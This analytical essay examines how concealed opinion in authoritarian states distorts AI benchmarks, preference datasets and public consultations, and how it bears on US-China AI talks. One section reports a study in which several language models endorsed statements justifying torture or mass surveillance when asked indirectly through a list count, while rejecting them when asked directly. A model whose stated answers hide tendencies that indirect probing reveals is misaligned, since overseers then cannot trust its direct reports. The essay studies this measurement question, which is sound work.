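Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a benchmark called GlobalOpinionQA for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The researchers put the questions to one of Anthropic's models and compared how likely it was to choose each answer with the share of people in each country who had chosen it.

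The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave the economy a probability of about 1 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. When the researchers asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in that country.

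The World Values Survey samples respondents at random, which is better than using opt-in panels but does not prevent people from concealing their views. In its 2018 wave, according to Hickel, 94.6 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government. Durmus and colleagues use the published percentages without correcting for concealment, and acknowledge inheriting the surveys' weaknesses. Some questions also count "don't know" or a refusal as an answer, so a model that matched a country perfectly would have to decline as often as the respondents did, including those who declined out of fear.

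Later datasets record which chatbot answers people prefer, instead of reusing polls. PRISM recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries. *MVPBench* (2025), a benchmark of 24,020 items, reports the same numbers of people and countries. When the PRISM researchers invited people back for *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 returned. One of them was born in China, none lived there, and nearly half lived in Britain or the United States.

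### A low score for an accurate answer

GlobalOpinionQA scores similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are. Suppose that 95 percent of a country's respondents say in a survey that they approve of their government, but only 65 percent privately do. The USC team's article, *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, gives similar estimates for China. Suppose also that a model gives "approve" a probability of 65 percent, which matches private opinion.

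The calculation compares each set of percentages with the midpoint between them. The survey is (0.95, 0.05), the model is (0.65, 0.35) and the midpoint is (0.80, 0.20). With base-2 logarithms:

survey against midpoint = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.20) = 0.136

model against midpoint = 0.65 × log₂(0.65/0.80) + 0.35 × log₂(0.35/0.20) = 0.088

distance = √((0.136 + 0.088) ÷ 2) = 0.33

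The model's score is 1 − 0.33, or 0.67. With natural logarithms it would be 0.72. Other models would do better by being less accurate:

| Approval according to the model (%) | Score against the survey | Score against private opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 95 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

A model that claims nobody in the country disapproves of the government scores 0.84, well above the model that is right.

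A model's overall score for a country changes much less, because the benchmark averages over many questions, most of them unrelated to the government. If five questions in every hundred had a gap this wide and the model was perfect on the rest, its average would still be 0.98. The gap is probably also smaller for questions about AI in general. If KPMG's 69 percent for China should really be 63, as the candour rate for local government implies, a model that answered 63 would score 0.95.

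The example also assumes that 65 percent is the true figure. If artificial deflation accounts for much of the gap in the Chinese list experiments, private approval is higher than that and the model should lose points. Both problems would affect a benchmark more if it contained only political questions, and concealment could make models trained mostly on Western text look further from Chinese opinion than they are.

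### Turning survey answers into training data

Survey answers can be used to benchmark a model, which leaves it unchanged, or to train it. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which covers nationally representative samples in 92 countries. The survey merges the World Values Survey with a European counterpart, so China and Russia are very probably among the 92. *PLURAL* turned people's answers into invented scenarios, each paired with a response the person would presumably prefer and one they would presumably reject. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to give the preferred kind of response.

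In a hypothetical scenario, a user might ask whether to believe an official report on a factory accident. A respondent who told the survey that she trusts the government would generate a pair of responses in which the better one is to believe the report. With 100 respondents like those in the scoring example, 95 pairs would favour believing the report and 5 would favour doubting it, whereas honest answers would have produced 65 and 35. The trained model would then advise users in that country to trust officials more readily than most of them privately would.

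In the PLURAL study, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models and found the responses more representative of their countries' values. All three countries hold competitive elections. The same check would be less informative in China, because a judge who gave guarded answers to the survey would have the same reason to be guarded when rating a response that criticises the government.

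### Asking the public how an AI should behave

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 adults who had heard of generative AI through a survey company, matching the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements. The researchers trained a model on the most widely accepted statements. It showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own rules and did equally well on language and mathematics tests.

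To choose the statements, the researchers multiplied the shares who agreed in each of two opinion groups, which the software had identified from the votes. The product had to reach about 0.72, so a statement needed support in both groups. This protects minorities, but only if they vote honestly. Suppose that in an authoritarian state 85 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other privately agree that an AI should never criticise the government. The product is 0.51, and the statement fails. If half of those who disagree vote "agree" to be safe, the shares rise to 92.5 and 80 percent, the product rises to 0.74, and the statement becomes a rule. Concealment might even stop the software from finding the two groups, since it groups people only by their votes.

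OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people who could read English ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. The appendix appears to list China, Iran and Russia as places where participants were born, but not as places where they lived.

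Emigrants may speak more freely than people who stayed, although some will worry about relatives at home. They are also a poor guide to opinion in the countries they left, because people who dislike a government are more likely to leave. OpenAI lists several limitations, including the English requirement, but not the possibility that participants hid their views. People's rankings agreed with those of a model applying the Spec about 80 percent of the time. Political content was among the subjects on which they agreed least, so it matters who was in the sample.

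OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested and set others aside after internal review. It has also released CoVal, a dataset of the standards that participants wrote for judging AI answers. For someone in an authoritarian state, writing down what an AI ought to say about a political subject, as OpenAI asked participants to do, would be riskier than ticking a box.

The broadest consultation is Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people from 50 to 70 countries discuss AI online every two months. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page says the results should help steer model development and policy. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, also plans to use the answers to test how well AI systems represent particular communities. Participants come from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.

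Banks (2025) explains in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, an article on Prolific's website, that participant quotas match each region's share of the world's population. Where participants are hard to find, places go to anyone in the region, first come, first served. A quota for South-East Asia could therefore include many Filipinos and nobody from Vietnam.

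The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls the participants "a representative sample of the globe". Hadfield (2026), also from the project, found them less representative in *The Global Representativeness Index*. Hadfield's index adds up the differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population, halves the total and subtracts it from one. The Dialogues scored 0.60 on average by country, and 0.34 by country, gender and age together, where a sample of that size could score at most 0.79. After weighting to correct the imbalance, about 1,000 participants give roughly as much information as 189 people chosen at random.

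Leaving China out of a world survey would cap the country score at about 0.83, because China has about 17 percent of the world's people. The index does not measure whether respondents answer honestly, so a survey could get a perfect score even if all its Chinese respondents hid their views.

The *Index* reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Banks reports that 58 percent trust chatbots and 30 percent trust their representatives, which is a different claim. In either version, participants who fear their government would overstate their trust in politicians more than their trust in chatbots, so the true gap would be wider than reported.

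None of these consultations describes a check for whether participants hid their views, and researchers have little chance to win a nervous participant's trust in a one-off online study. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI and found that ten did not report where their participants came from. They add that survey participants rarely get to comment on how researchers interpret their answers.

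### Which opinion should a model match?

Correcting for concealment makes sense only if AI models should reflect people's private opinions. Durmus and colleagues set out to measure whose opinions a model reflects. They take no position on whether private opinion is the right target, or on how well a model should represent each country.

The case for using people's private opinions rests on fairness. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI should follow principles that are "widely held to be fair", chosen by a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. A government that can punish people for their answers has an advantage over them. If a developer trains a model on answers given out of fear, the government's advantage carries over to the model, which may have hundreds of millions of users.

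Nobody knows private opinion precisely. The USC team's own estimates from list experiments run from 50 to 70 percent, and the experiments lack placebos. To use these estimates, a developer, probably a foreign one, would have to replace what 95 percent of people said with its own estimate of what they meant. Applying one correction to all authoritarian states would be worse. Truex and Shen's *In Search of Self-Censorship* found more evidence of concealment in regimes where nobody can compete for the top office in an election, so a correction that suits China could be far too large elsewhere.

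Researchers can at least observe expressed opinion, and it influences behaviour, since people decide whether to complain, protest or keep quiet partly by looking at what others say. A model that predicts poll results, or helps a company guess how the public will react to a statement, should match what people say openly. Developers who use expressed opinion also do not have to decide who is sincere.

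But when people hide their criticism, a chatbot that repeats expressed opinion can make them even less willing to speak. If the woman with the phone asks a chatbot how many people share her doubts about the cameras, the answer "one in twenty" will discourage her far more than "one in three".

Supporters of informed opinion can object to both targets, because censorship also shapes what people sincerely think, as the social credit experiment suggested. On this view, a model should reflect what people would think after hearing the arguments. Huang and colleagues trace this idea to deliberative theories of democracy, which value discussion over adding up preferences.

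Someone has to choose the evidence, however, and a foreign developer's choice may be no more neutral than a censor's. Discussion can also increase the danger to participants. In the format that Global Dialogues uses, participants write their thoughts and vote on one another's, which spreads arguments well but does little to hide opinions from the state.

For a chatbot that advises people, private opinion seems the best target of the three, provided the developer treats it as a range. A model that put approval anywhere between 50 and 70 percent would then lose no points. Where no usable estimate of private opinion exists, a benchmark could report its scores with and without questions about the government, to show how much they depend on the answers people have most reason to fake. Informed opinion is harder to use because researchers have measured it on very few subjects, but the idea behind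 it is a good reason for a chatbot to offer facts its users may not have seen.

### List experiments on language models

Developers train models to avoid certain answers, so a model's direct answers may be as misleading as a nervous person's. In February 2026 *Hidden Topics* applied the list method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, all since followed by newer models. It gave each model four statements, two true and two false, such as "Dolphins are mammals" and "The Earth is flat", and asked how many the model agreed with. In other runs it added a statement that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". It ran each version 100 times per model.

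Adding the statement about mass surveillance raised the count for all three models. The other three statements also raised it for Claude and Gemini, but hardly at all for GPT-5. When asked directly for a yes or no, Claude endorsed none of the four statements, and Gemini and GPT-5 endorsed only the one about mass surveillance. Adding a placebo statement, "The Sun rises in the West", did not change the counts.

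The placebo shows that the models didn't report higher numbers just because the list was longer. It is weaker evidence that they count opinions correctly, because the placebo statement is plainly false and, as in Russia, facts may be easier to count than opinions. A better test would use a harmless opinion that the models readily endorse when asked directly.

Unlike list experiments on people, this one gave the models no anonymity. Anyone can predict their answers to the four basic statements, so a count of 3 reveals that the model accepted the sensitive one. The gap between the two methods must therefore have another cause. Most likely, training had taught Claude and Gemini to reject torture when asked about it directly, but this carried over less well when they were asked for a number. *Hidden Topics* describes the results as tendencies that depend on the wording and settings, and warns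 against treating them as a model's beliefs.

Such results are even weaker evidence about people. A hundred runs of one model are repeated draws from the same system, so they don't show how opinions vary among a hundred citizens. Asking the model to play a citizen doesn't solve this. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 percent, but only about 31 percent of Russians had chosen that answer. A model asked to play a Chinese citizen would draw on polls and published text, and both leave out much of what people hide. Its training data may include anonymous complaints from foreign websites, but these aren't a reliable guide to how many people share them.

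Models are more useful for preparing a survey than for replacing one. Researchers could use them to find ambiguous statements or bad translations in a list before showing it to anyone who might get into trouble over it. List experiments could also test how training on survey data affects a model. If a model trained on Chinese answers expresses trust in the government when asked directly, but not when asked how many statements on a list it agrees with, the training has changed its answers in the first format but not the second.

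## Public opinion in US-China talks on AI risk

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to cooperate on "AI guardrails". Wang counts this among the trip's few concrete results. She also warned American negotiators not to mistake China's quiet debate about AI for public agreement. Her warning matters more now because the two governments have kept talking.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

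Little happened for four months. The two sides had signed nothing by mid-September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on AI chips.

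Trump sounded less keen in public. In the same week, he told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his second summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must stay "always under human control". China's commerce ministry announced that day that the first AI dialogue had already taken place (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

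On 26 September both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council calls it AI. The White House said both sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

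In November Bessent said the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Washington had tightened China's access to AI chips three days earlier, and that the leaders would meet again in Miami in mid-December. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

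Nothing announced so far deals with job losses, which large numbers of people in both countries expect, or with surveillance.

### Wang's argument

Wang's starting point, which is hard to dispute, is that AI meets far less organised resistance in China than in the United States. American digital rights groups, unions, environmental activists and parents campaign or sue over AI. Chinese users complain online about scams and lost jobs, but they have no independent organisations to turn complaints into pressure.

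She then attributes the lack of public objection to state control. Besides censoring some criticism of AI, the state has closed independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers since Xi took power in 2012. Company founders are careful too. Jack Ma, who founded the online retailer Alibaba, vanished from public view after criticising financial regulators. State control clearly explains why nobody organises, but it doesn't show that people would object if they could, because a censored country would be quiet whether or not people objected.

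Under heavy censorship, public silence is weak evidence of what people think of AI. Suppose an observer thinks the Chinese public is equally likely to be content with AI or discontented. If people could speak freely, the chance of silence might be 80 percent if they were content and 20 percent if they weren't, so silence should raise the observer's confidence in contentment from 50 to 80 percent. Under heavy censorship, those chances might be 95 and 90 percent, and silence would raise that confidence only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 percent. Wang is right that silence isn't consent, but it is hardly evidence of dissent either. Her stronger claim, that it "hardly reflects genuine public consensus", needs support from surveys, and the surveys suggest that a good deal of the enthusiasm is real.

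For the Chinese government, Wang argues, AI safety includes the safety of the regime. Chinese law requires providers and users of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and tests of Chinese models have found systematic limits on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. China's account of the September summit referred to jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). An American official might take that to mean cyberattacks, while a Chinese one might include a satirical video of Xi. An agreement to share testing methods would be ambiguous in the same way unless it listed what the tests are for.

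Wang concludes that negotiators who treat Beijing's priorities as the full range of Chinese concerns risk strengthening the system that suppresses the rest. That risk seems real for a vague pledge against "misuse" but small for a telephone line to report accidents. Governments can make useful agreements without representing every concern of their citizens. Washington doesn't represent all of Americans' concerns either. Most Americans favour regulating AI, but Trump went to Shenzhen opposed to global rules. Unlike people in China, though, Americans can safely criticise their government's position in public, so foreign negotiators can read about their concerns.

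### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

Wang concedes that the party-state responds to some social concerns, "on terms set by the state". How much it responds matters because public worries that reach officials may also come up in US-China talks.

In early 2024, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked about a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven AI risks by how much they worried about each over the coming decade. Jobs came sixth. When he repeated the exercise in early 2026, jobs came second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the rest. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan calls these surveys "very unscientific", and the participants may not have shared their deepest beliefs, but the change fits what happened to policy.

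Several of his contacts independently traced the shift to Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu was expanding its driverless taxis in 2024. That June, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but the lines on robotaxis spread widely. About two weeks later, a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not badly hurt, and robotaxis became a top trending topic on Chinese social media.

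Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute. He found no trace of this online. It may be a rumour, or censors may have removed every mention, which he thinks would be unusually thorough. He finds the story somewhat plausible because an online quarrel seems too small to have changed official thinking so much, and because the Party takes collective action over money very seriously.

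The Wuhan explanation may still be too simple. Pay had stagnated and young people had struggled to find work since the end of the COVID lockdowns, so officials had other reasons to worry about jobs. People also like to explain a gradual change by one memorable event. The policy documents came at least a year after the events in Wuhan. In the second half of 2025, the government's plan for spreading AI through the economy called for assessments of employment risk, and in March 2026 the new Five-Year Plan mentioned AI's effect on jobs. The assessments were not mandatory. The labour ministry promised further measures in January, but nothing concrete had appeared two months later. The State Council's advice to slow down in labour-intensive industries came in October.

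Officials have also tried to calm public worry about AI. One state newspaper wrote that "technological anxiety" must be controllable, like AI, and told platforms to stop warning people that they would fall behind without AI. Sheehan argues more broadly that a government that censors heavily must also watch closely what makes people angry. Public opinion therefore influences Chinese policy, but officials decide which parts of it to act on. They responded to anger about threats to people's livelihoods, but Lao Dongyan lost a social media account for objecting to surveillance.

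Sheehan relays a rumour that He Lifeng, a vice premier, became personally worried about AI and employment and commissioned a study. Bessent brought the American proposal to He Lifeng in September. Sheehan warns readers to be very sceptical of the rumour, but if it is true, one of Beijing's main negotiators on AI already has a domestic reason to care how fast it spreads.

### Whom people trust to govern AI

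Li's parallel surveys come closest to measuring what the American and Chinese publics think of the parties to the talks. Respondents in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Li sees this pattern as an obstacle to cooperation.

A cautious Chinese respondent would overstate trust in Beijing and might understate trust in Washington, because praising a rival could look disloyal. Both errors make the gap in trust look wider than it is. Suppose 85 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted their own government on AI and 25 percent said they trusted the American one. If the first figure were 14 points too high, as in the average study of authoritarian regimes, and the second 10 points too low, the true figures would be 71 and 35. The gap would shrink from 60 points to 36,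 but Beijing would remain far ahead.

Beijing's lead over the groups in the middle is less secure. If 65 percent of people trusted research institutes, which few would be afraid to criticize, Beijing would stay ahead after a 14-point correction but fall behind after a correction of 28.5 points, the figure the USC team found. Concealment could therefore change which group ranks first in China, but it is unlikely to change the one at the bottom.

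Li also found that people who think AI benefits society and who support international cooperation trust a wide range of actors more, including the rival country. Fear of the state can't easily explain why Chinese respondents with these views trust the US more, since expressing trust in Washington wouldn't please the state. A simpler explanation is that some people give high scores to everything. Li reasonably suggests that stressing shared benefits may narrow the trust gap, but the surveys show only a correlation between these attitudes. An experiment that gave such a message to a random half of respondents would test the suggestion.

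### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat Chinese enthusiasm for AI as a strategic asset. The jobs episode suggests that Beijing does face pressure at home to limit AI, and that American restraint would not necessarily hand China the lead. Wang writes that low popular resistance gives China a "clear competitive edge", but she also explains that much of the quiet comes from control. Readers who miss that explanation might conclude that Beijing faces no such pressure.

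It's unclear whether quiet at home helps Beijing in the negotiations. Wang expects Washington to arrive under pressure from an open debate and Beijing to arrive with one position. But the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator constrained at home can hold out for better terms. An American official can say that Congress or the voters would never accept a weak deal, but a Chinese official who says the same about the public is less convincing because the state does so much to shape what the public says.

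No study has shown that most Chinese people secretly want AI development to slow down. The closest evidence is Corvino and Li's survey of Beijing students, in which 35 percent favoured a worldwide pause on large AI systems. For a majority to have wanted a pause, more than 23 percent of the other students must have hidden that view. This is possible but has not been shown, and students at two elite universities are a poor guide to the country. Even the largest correction to KPMG's figures leaves Chinese opinion about evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and many people who see more risks than benefits would still not want a pause.

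"Slowing down" AI can mean that employers introduce it more slowly or that developers build the most advanced models more slowly. Chinese people may well want employers to slow down, and since October the government has partly agreed with them. But someone who fears China falling behind America could support that and still oppose slowing the development of advanced models. Negotiators will learn very little from a survey question that doesn't separate the two.

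A negotiator who assumed that most Chinese people privately disagree with Beijing on AI would be relying on public pressure that may not exist and that would have trouble reaching Xi even if it did. American campaigners for a treaty may find the assumption attractive because it implies that Beijing's position is fragile.

### Would the public hold Beijing to a promise?

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a public commitment and then abandoning it. The prospect of this damage makes a leader's promises more believable to foreigners. Scholars long assumed that elected leaders could make more believable promises because voters can remove them.

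Jessica Weeks's *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) challenged the idea that democracies make more credible threats than autocracies. She argued that most autocrats depend on powerful insiders who can punish them much as voters would. For this to make a threat credible, the insiders must be able and willing to act together against the leader and must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that punishment is possible. In her data on international disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in making credible threats.

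China fits Weeks's theory less well under Xi than it once did. Party insiders have let him remove the limit on his terms, and foreigners can see very little of what happens at the top of the Party. A promise on AI would therefore carry a weak audience cost even if some senior officials cared about it. The theory also makes most opinion surveys irrelevant, because the people who matter in it are a small number of senior officials, and no pollster questions them about AI. Sheehan's dozen policy advisers are probably the closest anyone outside China has come to reaching them.

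In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Beijing can use street protests to show foreign governments how much public opinion constrains it. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the government allowed anti-American protests, which made backing down look politically risky. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, it prevented such protests, which suggested a willingness to compromise.

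If the same logic applies to AI, censorship is a signal. A Chinese government that let laid-off workers protest against AI would be signaling to Washington that China needed AI to advance more slowly. By limiting such protests, Beijing keeps more options in negotiations, and foreigners learn less about what it needs. But Weiss's cases involve anger at America, and nationalism would more likely make concessions on AI harder. Li's finding that Chinese respondents trust the United States least also suggests this.

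In two survey experiments in China, published in 2019 as *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested how far the government can manage such feelings. Respondents disapproved more when the government did nothing after explicitly threatening force, much as an audience in a democracy might. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed, and they approved more of restraint when the government justified it by promising future success. Respondents received different versions at random, so any general caution about criticizing the government should mostly cancel out when the versions are compared. The experiments concerned territorial disputes, which arouse stronger feelings than AI model testing does.

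This work suggests that Chinese public opinion would neither stop Beijing from signing an AI agreement nor force it to comply with one. The government could present restraint as patience, and if it later broke its word, censors could limit the discussion. Washington would need grounds for confidence that don't depend on Chinese citizens being able to complain, such as verification. At the UN Security Council in September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

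### What the two governments can agree on anyway

Some cooperation doesn't need public support. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages. It found strong or moderate overlap on algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems, the use of AI to improve safety, and the importance of including many stakeholders. These documents record what governments and companies say they want, so survey respondents' caution can't distort them. However, both have their own reasons to sound agreeable in official documents.

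Cooperation on reliability, the incident channel and the military understanding could each work whether 40 percent or 87 percent of Chinese people trust AI. Reliability is the easiest place to start, because engineers in both countries want systems that don't fail unexpectedly and can compare testing methods without surveying the public. The incident channel needs a list of reportable incidents and staff on call at night. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments also need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. The military understanding depends on rules for commanders.

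The two governments agree less about including stakeholders than they appear to. Both can endorse the phrase, but in China the state decides who counts as a stakeholder, and it has closed most of the organisations that would want to take part. Wang's criticism of the talks is strongest on this point. American negotiators could ask for independent Chinese researchers to attend, though any who came would have to be careful about what they said.

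Public opinion matters more when the talks turn to how fast employers adopt AI, or to limits that people would notice in their daily lives. Officials discussing those subjects will want to know what the other country's citizens would accept, and a list experiment on AI could help them find out. It would be better if the two governments did not commission it. Beijing would have to approve the survey in any case, but respondents who learned that both governments had ordered it would have another reason to give the politically safe answer.
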